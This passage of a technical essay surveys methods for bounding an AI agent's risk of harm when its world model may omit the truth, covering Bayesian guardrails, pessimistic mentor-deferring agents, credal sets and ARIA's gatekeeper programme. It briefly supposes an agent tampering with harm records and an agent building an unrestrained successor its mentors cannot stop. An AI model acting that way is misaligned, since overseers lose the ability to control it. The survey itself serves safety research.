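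In general, W never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its current price, an investor could buy it, sell at that point and make money on average. So W has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, and belief in the truth has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior.

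In the waterworks table, the probability of the sticking-valve theory has fallen from 0.25 to 0.001, less than a hundredth of its starting value. If the theory were true, a drop this large would have had at most a 1% chance of happening. This is a reason to leave the theory out of the bound, but it doesn't prove that the valve is sound.

### The weak bound and the strong bound

The weak bound, Proposition 4.3, holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

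P(harm under the true theory) ≤ largest product in the class / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The true hypothesis is in the class, so the largest product is at least the current belief in the true hypothesis times its probability of harm. By Proposition 4.2, that belief is at least δ times the true hypothesis's prior. Dividing the largest product by δ times this prior therefore gives at least the true probability of harm. In the waterworks example with δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0018 / (0.01 × 0.25) = 0.72.

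Proposition 4.5 is stronger. It ranks the theories by current belief and keeps each one whose belief is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at all times. At the waterworks, α has to be below 0.0025. Setting α = 0.002 keeps the first three theories, so the bound is 0.2.

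Both bounds depend on the prior of the true theory. The weak bound divides by it, and the strong bound uses it to limit α. The table shows what happens as that prior shrinks, with δ fixed at 0.01.

| Prior of the true theory | The weak bound multiplies the largest product by | The strong bound needs α below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 0.0025 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | undefined (division by zero) | 0, which no positive α satisfies |

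With a prior of one in a million, the weak bound is not very useful. Certifying a risk of 10⁻⁶, the figure in the original waterworks model, would require every theory's product to be below 10⁻¹⁴. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this factor could push the bound far above 1, which is a well-known limit.

The strong bound never exceeds 1, but with such a small α it becomes very cautious. If the leading theory has half the probability, the other half could be spread evenly over 50 million theories, and all of them would stay on the list. Just one that predicts disaster would block the action. Whoever sets α also has to guess the prior of a theory nobody has identified, much as someone had to supply ε in the formula for a possibly wrong model.

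If the true theory has a prior of zero, neither bound gives any information. By Cromwell's rule, no data can raise that theory's probability above zero, and the probabilities of the remaining theories may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a class that assigns positive probability only to two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same margin. If the biases are 60% and 40%, each head multiplies the odds for the first coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, 20 more heads than tails makes the odds over 3,000 to 1. Over an endless series of tosses, the system becomes nearly certain of each wrong theory infinitely many times.

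With independent data, belief usually concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, where closeness means how well a theory predicts the data as a whole. Rare accidents contribute very little to the data, so the closest theory in the class can still be badly wrong about them.

The class can also contain both the true theory and a dangerous rival that the data never distinguish from it, as with the entered and stored rewards of the agent in the sealed room. In the version that Bengio and colleagues consider, the harm variable means under one theory that harm has occurred, and under the other that somebody has recorded harm. The data cannot separate the two as long as the recording works. The strong bound works fairly well here, since a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block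 the first attempt at tampering, but only because that theory is in the class.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a simulated gambling machine whose arms pay different rewards. It had ten arms, each described by ten binary features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten binary values determined which features paid, and every reward included noise. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, learned from the rewards it received, and tended to pull the arms it expected to pay best.

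If a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent therefore had to trade reward against safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. There were four guardrails:

- One used the cautious theory from the result for independent data, although the data here were not independent.
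- One used the strong bound, with various values of α.
- One used the average probability of harm across the theories.
- One cheated by using the true theory.

Over 10,000 episodes at each setting, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the rejection threshold was low, but many when it was 0.1. This is unsurprising, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in about 93% of episodes. The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at low thresholds, but at higher ones it often failed to prevent them and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. The strong-bound guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse.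 The cautious-theory guardrail was about as conservative as the strong-bound guardrail with a low α.

In a separate test without guardrails, the researchers checked how often the strong bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, but for actions with a true risk of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, so someone who validates a guardrail by its average accuracy could miss that it underestimates the risk of the more dangerous ones.

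The guarantee covers only very small values of α. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires α below about 0.00001, and there is no guarantee when α is above about 0.001.

The experiment does not test what happens when the true theory is missing from the class, because the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered. Every theory also had the right noise and the right rule for explosions. Suppose the bandit also exploded whenever someone pulled the same arm three times in a row. No theory in the class includes that rule, so every guardrail, even the cheating one, could approve the third pull. The results are more informative about how much caution reduced the agent's performance, which was a lot even in this very simple world.

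### A class that contains every computable theory

If the bounds fail only when the true hypothesis is missing from the class, an obvious remedy is to make the class so large that it must include the truth. The most ambitious version is universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the data. Each program's prior probability halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs start out much more probable than long ones.

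Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace universal induction to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. Universal induction keeps every consistent theory but gives the simpler ones more weight. They argue that any problem of induction, including classification and estimating numerical relationships, can be turned into predicting how a sequence continues. They compare Solomonoff's prior to set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics, and suggest that the problem of formalizing optimal induction is arguably solved.

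Universal induction helps with unrepresented events. A program that predicts the waterworks' sensor readings can have any internal states, and in some programs those states will behave like a tanker that sometimes empties its load into the wrong tank. The hypothesis class therefore includes theories with variables that no engineer thought of, although the data are still the same few readings.

The drawback is that most theories get an extremely small prior. A 20-bit program has a prior of about one in a million. A 1,000-bit program, as long as a 125-character sentence, has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the weak bound would multiply the largest product by about 10³⁰³. A program that describes a waterworks accurately would probably be much longer.

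Data can make up for a small prior. After a long period of safe operation, the posterior can serve as the new prior, and the true hypothesis may by then have a substantial share of the probability. But data cannot separate programs that have made the same predictions so far. If one program includes a tanker that has never yet gone to the wrong tank and another includes no tanker, the odds between them after 30 years without a wrong delivery depend mostly on the programs' lengths. Those lengths depend on the choice of programming language, so the odds are a weak basis for estimating the risk of a wrong delivery.

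The strong bound avoids estimating that risk by keeping every plausible theory on the list, so a theory that predicts disaster can remain there too. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still be consistent with any amount of data. One such theory predicts normal operation until the next time the controller raises the dose, and disaster after that. A universal class contains a theory like this for every action the controller could take.

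### Computability and predictors inside their own world

No computer can carry out universal induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next symbol and no general method can identify them all in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the theory as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. That is reasonable, but the argument for using a universal class was that it leaves no hypothesis out. An approximation that examines only some programs may leave out the true one, and the bounds are then no longer guaranteed to hold.

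Another objection is that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. Suppose two controllers at neighbouring waterworks draw from the same river, and each must predict how much the other will take. Each considers every program that needs at most a million steps per decision. Running all those programs takes far more than a million steps, so neither controller is in the other's class of hypotheses. Doubling the limit does not help, because it also makes both controllers slower. Game theorists say that beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do, and here neither controller's beliefs do. An agent that chooses actions by exact universal induction has the same problem with another agent like itself, since no program can compute what the other will do.

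Theorists have constructed hypothesis classes that avoid this regress, but they rely on a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the device. The difficulty also seems less serious for a controller whose surroundings hardly react to it than for an AI whose predictions people read and act on.

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system of that kind called Scientist AI. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), gives it a Bayesian posterior over theories, which is its belief in each theory after updating on the data. This posterior favours simple theories that fit the data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later presented the formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

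They acknowledge that a predictor inside its own world is hard to model, citing Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency. To address this, they represent each published prediction as a variable that somebody sets from outside, and allow only causal models in which published predictions cannot affect the data already collected. The predictor can then forecast the effects of its own answers without circularity.

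However, the paper still formally requires at least one causal model in the class to be correct, and every model in the class starts with a positive prior. In support of this requirement, the paper points out that the models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

The outcome space is also much larger than in an ordinary world model. Its basic variables are true-or-false statements, so "a driver has emptied aluminium sulphate into the contact tank" can be one of them. That fills the most basic gap in the waterworks model. But the system can be able to express an event without taking it into account. The predictor answers queries about particular statements, and a separate component suggests other statements that may be relevant. If neither the query nor the suggestions concern deliveries, the answer may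 still not account for them.

The main safety theorem in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues does not fill this gap either, because it concerns the danger that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem bounds the probability of this by multiplying two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

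The theorem measures danger using the posterior rather than the unknown truth. If the posterior does not account for wrong deliveries, the theorem can hold while the system approves an action that leads to one. The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The earlier paper suggested using partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly, but left this as an open problem.

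### The pessimistic agent

Instead of computing a bound on harm, a designer can build an agent that avoids doing anything for the first time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe such an agent, which learns to earn reward and can hand control to a trusted mentor. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

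1. It updates its belief in every world model in its class, using its history of actions, observations and rewards.
2. It ranks the models by belief and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share β (beta) of the total, such as 95%.
3. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. The plan with the highest worst case is its preferred plan, and that worst case is called the pessimistic value.
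4. It picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero. Their safety theorem is that, for any event E that has never happened, the agent will probably never be the first to make E happen, although the mentor might be. The theorem applies even if nobody has described E in advance or thought of it.

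The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens. Until then, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so the copy's share of belief stays at a fixed fraction c of the true world's share. The models outside the top group together hold less than 1 − β, so if the copy holds more than that, it must be in the top group. The worst case for any action that causes E is then zero, and the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

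The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × prior of the true world)

With a prior of one in a million and c equal to one in a thousand, keeping this below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹, so the agent would have to take into account at least 99.999999999% of its belief. The formula also fails if the prior is zero. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption harmless if the class contains every world model that a program can approximate in a certain sense, and they expect a period of mentor-led experience to make the effective prior quite large. They concede that the resulting agent is intractable to compute.

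### Events that leave no trace in the agent's history

In this theorem, an event is a set of histories. Each history lists the agent's past actions, observations and rewards and ends with its latest action. A computer must be able to decide, within fixed limits on time and memory, whether a history is in the set. This definition covers many things that designers would never think to list. If the waterworks controller orders its own chemicals, "the first order from a supplier we have never used" is an event, and a sufficiently pessimistic controller would probably leave that decision to its mentor.

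The definition cannot distinguish between two days with the same history, even if a new driver fills the wrong tank on one of them. Any set of histories includes both days or neither, so "the tank holds the wrong chemical" is not an event in the theorem's sense. The agent may therefore treat the two days alike no matter how pessimistic it is.

A sensor can give the agent something to react to. If the works measures acidity, "the latest reading is more acidic than any before" is an event. Once such a reading arrives, every action the agent could take belongs to the event, so with high probability the mentor takes over. At Lowermoor this might have brought in a person on the first evening, but the chemical would already have been in the water. The guarantee also covers only the first time the event happens. If the mentor carries on as usual and the rewards stay normal, the imaginary copy of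 the world is refuted and the agent may resume control.

The theorem also relies on the mentor never causing the event, which can be harder to ensure than it sounds. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives more reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an outside observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices are not those of a fair coin. This would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. Together with the safety theorem, the example implies that if the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor will usually make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and an ordinary choice by the mentor is then enough to reach it.

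### Safety without the prior of the truth

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design whose safety guarantee does not depend on the true world's prior probability. The agent believes that rewards could be as low as −L, for some large L, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

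The agent uses a universal class of hypotheses. For any short rule that picks out the present moment as new, such as "stop the first time E happens", this class includes programs that match experience so far and then give a reward of −L forever. The shorter the rule, the more probability the agent assigns to these programs, and with a large enough L they bring the expected value below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant that does not depend on E.

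The proof compares programs inside the class and never uses the weight of the true world. As far as I can tell, the safety guarantee would therefore hold even if the class did not contain the true world.

The prior of the truth still affects how useful the agent is. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/prior), where γ measures how much the agent values later rewards. If L is a million, γ is 0.99 and the prior is one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 billion steps, or roughly 2,600 years at one decision per minute. The true number may be far smaller. If the prior is zero, however, the formula gives no limit, and the mentor might have to make most of the decisions.

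Ebtekar and Cohen mention several other drawbacks. The agent is not computable. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires going beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and its mentors might then be powerless to stop it.

Since the events are still sets of histories, increasing L does not help with a wrong delivery that leaves every reading normal.

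## Sets of probabilities and open-world models

The Bayesian methods above need a precise prior for every theory and a precise probability of harm under each theory. A modeller who cannot justify that precision can instead use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to an event is the event's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. To certify a system, a verifier checks that the upper probability of harm is below the permitted risk.

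In the waterworks model, an unsafe dose requires two sensors to misread. Suppose the first misreads with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The engineers know only that, if the first misreads, the second also misreads with a probability between 1 in 1,000 (if the failures are independent) and 1 in 10. The probability that both misread then lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the verifier uses 10⁻⁴. Giving the two extremes equal weight would yield about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but a credal set doesn't require anyone to decide how likely each extreme is.

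Although this set is infinite, the verifier needs to check only two of its members. Credal sets are convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and the probability a mixture gives an event lies between the probabilities those two members give it. As Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019) note in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, the lower and upper probabilities therefore always come from extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of others.

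### The contamination model

One of the simplest credal sets comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it in the 1960s to study how a few bad measurements affect an estimate. It mixes the model's distribution P with an arbitrary distribution R:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here ε is the share of behaviour that the model may have wrong. If P gives harm a probability of p, the worst R is one in which harm is certain, so

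upper probability of harm = (1 − ε)p + ε

The lower probability is (1 − ε)p, which occurs when harm never happens under R. If p is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, the upper probability is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001, or about 0.001. That is roughly a thousand times the in-model bound, and nearly all of it comes from ε. Because R can equal P, the modeller needs only an upper limit on the share.

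This is the earlier formula for a region U outside the model, with ε in place of u and harm certain inside the region. If R is a distribution over the model's own outcomes, the set still cannot represent a burst pipe or a wrong delivery. But the upper probability would be the same if R covered a larger outcome space, because no distribution can give harm a probability above 1. The figure of 0.001 therefore holds for unrepresented events too, if someone can justify ε as a limit on their probability.

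Learning from data is awkward in this model, because R could be a distribution that gives probability 1 to both the record so far and harm tomorrow. Suppose both pumps run every day for a year. The theory of separate faults gives this record a probability of 0.9604³⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, although no other record is more likely. If ε is one in a thousand, this R has a weight of 0.001, against about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the theory of separate faults. Applying Bayes' rule to every member of the set then raises the upper probability of harm tomorrow to about 0.9996, after a year without a failure.

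A modeller can avoid this by allowing a new share ε each day, much as in the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues. Tomorrow's bound is then the same whatever has happened so far, so it doesn't collapse after an uneventful year, but it also doesn't improve after a century of safe operation.

### Balls around the model

Another way to define a credal set is to include every distribution within some distance of P. How distance is measured determines whether the set can include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under P.

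A common choice is the relative entropy,

D(Q‖P) = sum over outcomes x of Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

If Q gives some outcome a probability of 0.01 and P gives it zero, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and so is D(Q‖P). A ball of any finite radius around P therefore excludes every such Q. The ball can still include distributions that give much higher probabilities to events that are unlikely under P. With a radius of 0.001, the highest probability of harm within the ball is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ if P gives harm a probability of 10⁻⁶, but it is zero if P gives harm a probability of zero.

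Reversing the roles of P and Q changes this. D(P‖Q) weights the logarithms by P, so an outcome with P(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, and Q may give it some probability. Two other distances also allow it:

- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event.
- The Wasserstein distance treats probability as sand that someone has to move from one outcome to another. It multiplies the amount moved by how far it travels, and takes the cheapest way of turning P into Q.

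The table applies each set to the shared-cable theory of the two pumps. In this theory, both pumps run with probability 0.98, both stop with probability 0.02, and pump A never stops alone.

| Credal set | Highest probability that A alone stops |
|---|---|
| D(Q‖P) at most 0.01 | 0 |
| D(P‖Q) at most 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein distance at most 0.01, where changing one pump's state is a distance of 1 | 0.01 |
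| Contamination with ε = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last four rows are almost the same, but the Wasserstein ball takes into account how far apart outcomes are. Both pumps running and both stopped are a distance of 2 apart, so this ball lets the probability that both stop rise from 0.02 to only 0.025, whereas total variation allows 0.03. This is useful if small departures from the model are more plausible than large ones, but the modeller has to specify the distance between any two outcomes, which nobody can do for an outcome they have not thought of.

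All of these balls contain distributions over the same four outcomes. A modeller worried that one of those outcomes has wrongly been given zero probability should avoid the first ball, but none of the other balls adds a burst pipe to the set of outcomes.

### Possibilities without probabilities

The earlier example listed a tanker driver's possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The corresponding credal set contains every way of dividing probability among the listed behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A nondeterministic model stays readable because it predicts less. They would also let a single world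 model combine rigorous models of the engineering with weaker models of how it interacts with society.

Treating all the listed possibilities as equally likely may have no obvious meaning, because many sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure, as Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme. Suppose a pump delivers between 10 and 30 litres of water per second, and the dose is unsafe below 15. If all flow rates are equally likely, the probability of an unsafe dose is 25%. The engineers could equally describe the pump by the time it takes to fill a 3,000-litre tank, which is between 100 and 300 seconds, with the dose unsafe above 200. If all filling times are equally likely, the probability is 50%. A nondeterministic model avoids the arbitrary choice between flow rate and filling time, but its upper probability of an unsafe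 dose is 1 unless the engineers find a reason to exclude flows below 15 litres per second.

When a model mixes nondeterminism with probability, the worst-case risk can depend on who chooses first and what they can see. Suppose the controller picks one of two tanks at random to drain, a driver fills one of the two, and harm follows if they pick the same tank. The probability of harm is one half if the driver has to choose first, but in the worst case it rises to one if the driver can see the controller's pick before choosing. A verifier therefore has to know what each party can see before choosing, and would understate the risk by wrongly assuming that the driver cannot see the controller's pick.

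### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single distribution. This allows partial hypotheses, which constrain some features of the world and leave the rest free. For example, a partial hypothesis might be that both pumps run on every even-numbered day. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives this probability 1, whatever probabilities it assigns to events on odd-numbered days. An ordinary Bayesian theory would have to give probabilities for the odd-numbered days as well.

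The agent has a prior over these sets. For each plan, it calculates the worst expected reward within each set and averages the results according to its prior. It then picks the plan with the highest average. If a partial hypothesis is true, the agent can learn to rely on it and earn at least the reward it guarantees, without knowing anything about the features the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

Partial hypotheses weaken the most troublesome assumption of the Bayesian bounds, that the exact truth is in the hypothesis class. In the earlier example of the fair coin, an ordinary Bayesian who considered only 40% and 60% as possible chances of heads never settled on either. The partial hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% on every toss is true of the fair coin and of many other coins that nobody has listed.

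The contamination model is a special case in which the agent gives weight 1 − ε to the exact model and ε to a hypothesis that constrains nothing. Infra-Bayesianism also allows many hypotheses that constrain some things and leave others open. For the waterworks, a useful one would be that the acidity valve from the earlier example works.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own update rule. If an agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set and then chooses by the worst case again, it may abandon a plan it judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by tracking, for each distribution, the probability it gave to what the agent saw and the utility the agent expected under it from the cases that did not happen.

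Leaving part of the world unconstrained does not make it harmless. If the only hypothesis about water quality concerns acidity, the upper probability of harm is still 1, because the water could contain poisons that the valve would let through. The constraints must also concern something the agent's framework can express. A partial hypothesis about acidity can leave out tankers, but someone still has to include acidity.

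### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has tried to turn such ideas into engineering tools. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* described the Safeguarded AI programme as a £59 million effort to build AI agents and decision tools with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check another AI's actions against a world model and a safety specification.

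In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple calls for one framework that covers both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, which he identifies with nondeterminism. He wants a single monad, here a rule for chaining uncertain steps so that the uncertainty left by one step carries over correctly to the next. He observes that mathematicians had already found a structure that combines probability, nondeterminism and computations that never finish, and that researchers working on infra-Bayesianism, motivated entirely by AI safety, had independently found much the same one.

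The thesis also addresses the choice of ontology, the list of the kinds of things in the world. Dalrymple wants a "meta-ontology", a general language in which human experts and AI assistants can write and combine many such lists, rather than one list fixed by programmers. A water engineer could then add a model of road deliveries without rebuilding the model of the pipes. This makes omissions easier to repair, but someone still has to notice them.

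His criteria for the first applications also reduce the danger. He looked for problems, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains, that scientists already understand in principle and can measure in enough detail, but that are difficult because they have many interacting parts. An important missing variable seems less likely in such fields than in microbiology, for example, so success there would be weaker evidence about the more open-ended settings that worry critics.

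The programme has since changed considerably. ARIA had planned a competition to award £18 million to a single team that would adapt AI models to build world models and prove safety bounds. Part of the team's work would have been to search for the worst way of resolving each nondeterministic variable. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway.

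Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and verification. She considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She still wants one framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists imprecise probabilistic models, which include credal sets, as a more advanced target than ordinary probabilistic models. Her possible applications include water and wastewater operations.

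Starting with software makes sense for formal methods, since people design a program's states and can list them. But it postpones the harder test of whether sets of probabilities can give useful bounds where much of the ontology is uncertain. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine especially carefully. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

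### Facts missing from a database

Database researchers face a much more concrete version of the problem of omissions. Most databases rely on the closed-world assumption, which is that any fact not listed is false. This is often reasonable, since a flight missing from an airline's records almost certainly never took place.

A probabilistic database lists facts with a probability for each, usually treating them as independent. The closed-world assumption gives every unlisted fact a probability of zero. Strictly speaking, the database does not model unlisted facts at all, but *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) notes that this affects the answers in the same way as giving those facts a probability of zero.

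The assumption is false for databases that software compiles by reading the web, as Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck (2016) argue in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases*. Such software discards facts that seem improbable. In one such database, NELL, 99% of the remaining facts had a probability above 0.91. The software cannot keep everything, since storing the probability that each pair of seven billion people are siblings would alone take 196 exabytes, about a hundred times Google's estimated storage capacity at the time. When the software later adds a fact, its probability jumps from zero to a positive number, which Cromwell's rule forbids. In a shorter 2017 version of the paper, Ceylan and colleagues call this "an impossible induction for Bayesian learning".

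An open-world probabilistic database instead allows each unlisted fact to have any probability from 0 to a limit λ (lambda). The database then represents a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and each query has a lower and an upper probability.

Suppose the waterworks wants to know whether an untrained driver will deliver chemicals this month, and its database contains the following.

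| Driver | Delivers this month | Is untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brown | 0.5 | not listed |
| Clark | not listed | 0.4 |

Under the closed-world assumption, only Adams can be an untrained driver who delivers, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If λ is 0.05, Brown could also be untrained with a probability of up to 0.05, which gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and Clark could deliver with a probability of up to 0.05, which gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The probability that at least one of the three is an untrained driver who delivers is therefore between 0.09 and 1 − 0.91 × 0.975 × 0.98, or about 0.13.

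This was easy to calculate because an extra fact can only make the query more likely to be true. Setting every missing entry to λ therefore gives the upper probability, and setting them all to zero gives the lower one. Queries containing "not" are harder, and safety specifications often contain such conditions. If harm requires that no alarm sounds, an unlisted alarm would lower the probability of harm, so setting every missing entry to λ no longer gives the worst case. Ceylan and colleagues found a query of this kind that can be answered in time proportional to the size of a closed database but is NP-complete on an open one, so no efficient general method is known.

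The open-world version gives more sensible answers about real data. NELL assigned probability zero to the true statement that the actor Robert Pattinson worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke. In the open-world version, with λ at 0.3, the upper probability was 0.51 for that statement and 0.82 for the weaker statement that he had worked for some director.

An open-world model could have represented the Lowermoor delivery even if nobody had thought of it. Suppose a database has a relation "contains" between tanks and chemicals, and somebody has listed the contact tank, the storage tank, chlorine and aluminium sulphate. "The contact tank contains aluminium sulphate" is one of the four possible combinations. If nobody lists that statement, a closed-world database gives it probability zero, while an open-world one allows it a probability of up to λ. Many accidents may also combine familiar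 parts in an unfamiliar way, and an open-world model is an improvement for those.

The value of λ is much harder to justify at a waterworks than in NELL. When software discards every fact with a probability below 0.3, it makes sense to assume that the missing facts are below 0.3. But nobody calculated a probability for aluminium sulphate in the contact tank, so its absence from the model is no reason to assume that its probability is low.

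### Unknown numbers of objects

The database of Ceylan and colleagues has a fixed, finite list of objects, so it cannot represent a driver whose name is not on the list. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) removes this restriction. In one example, a table links the letters A, B and C to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The completed database adds the letter D and allows links between any of the four letters and any whole number. It gives each unlisted link to the number i a probability of 2⁻ⁱ. The probabilities have to shrink because if infinitely many independent facts each had a probability of 0.05, infinitely many of them would almost certainly be true.

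BLOG, short for Bayesian Logic, is a programming language that Brian Milch and colleagues designed for open-universe models, in which the number of objects is uncertain. A typical program gives a distribution for the number of aircraft in the sky and describes how each one produces blips on a radar screen. Given some blips, the system can infer how many aircraft there are, including ones nobody has identified.

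At the waterworks, a programmer could assume that the number of unrecorded deliveries in a year follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events, with an average of 2. If each delivery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going into the wrong tank, the probability of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − e^(−0.002), or about 0.2%. The programmer can calculate this without knowing who the drivers are or how many will come.

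| Model | Unlisted fact about listed objects | Object nobody listed | New type of object or relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world database | Probability 0 | Absent | Absent |
| Open-world database | Any probability up to λ | Absent | Absent |
| Infinite open-world database | A positive probability | Included, if it belongs to the infinite universe | Absent |
| BLOG program | As the program specifies | Included, with a distribution over how many there are | Absent |

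The last column is the same in every row because someone has to declare the types and relations before the model can create instances of them. The infinite database contains every whole number but only one relation. The BLOG program can represent a hundred more deliveries, but it can't represent a burst pipe if it has no type for pipes. A programmer could declare a type called "other hazard", but would then have to specify how often such hazards occur and what they do without knowing what they are.

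### When the worst case permits nothing

Widening a credal set makes it more likely to contain the truth, but usually also raises the upper probability of harm. In the query about untrained drivers, suppose the database also lists 1,000 people about whom it records nothing. If the probability that each person delivers and the probability that each is untrained can both be as high as 0.05, each person adds a chance of up to 0.0025 that an untrained person delivers. The upper probability then rises from 0.13 to about 0.93 without any new evidence about deliveries.

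Friedman and Van den Broeck found that upper probabilities in open-world databases tend to be very close to 1. In an example with 500 people, they consider the probability that at least one scientist lives in Los Angeles, and the probability that at least one lives in the much smaller Springfield. No person appears in more than one table, so both closed-world probabilities are zero. The open-world upper probabilities are 1 − 10⁻²⁹⁰ for Los Angeles and 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹ for Springfield.

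Their remedy is to limit the average probability in a table, using general statistics that are often available even when facts about individuals are not. They allowed at most 5% of people to be scientists, 50% to live in Los Angeles and 0.5% to live in Springfield. The upper probability that a scientist lives in Los Angeles was still 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, but for Springfield it fell to 0.96. If being a scientist had nothing to do with where people live, the probability for Springfield under these limits would be only about 12%. The bound is much higher because, in the worst case, the probability allowed for being a scientist and the probability allowed for living in Springfield can fall on the same few people. Limiting averages can therefore tighten the bound, but ruling out such combinations takes further knowledge. The constrained bounds are also harder to compute, sometimes even when the ordinary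 query is easy.

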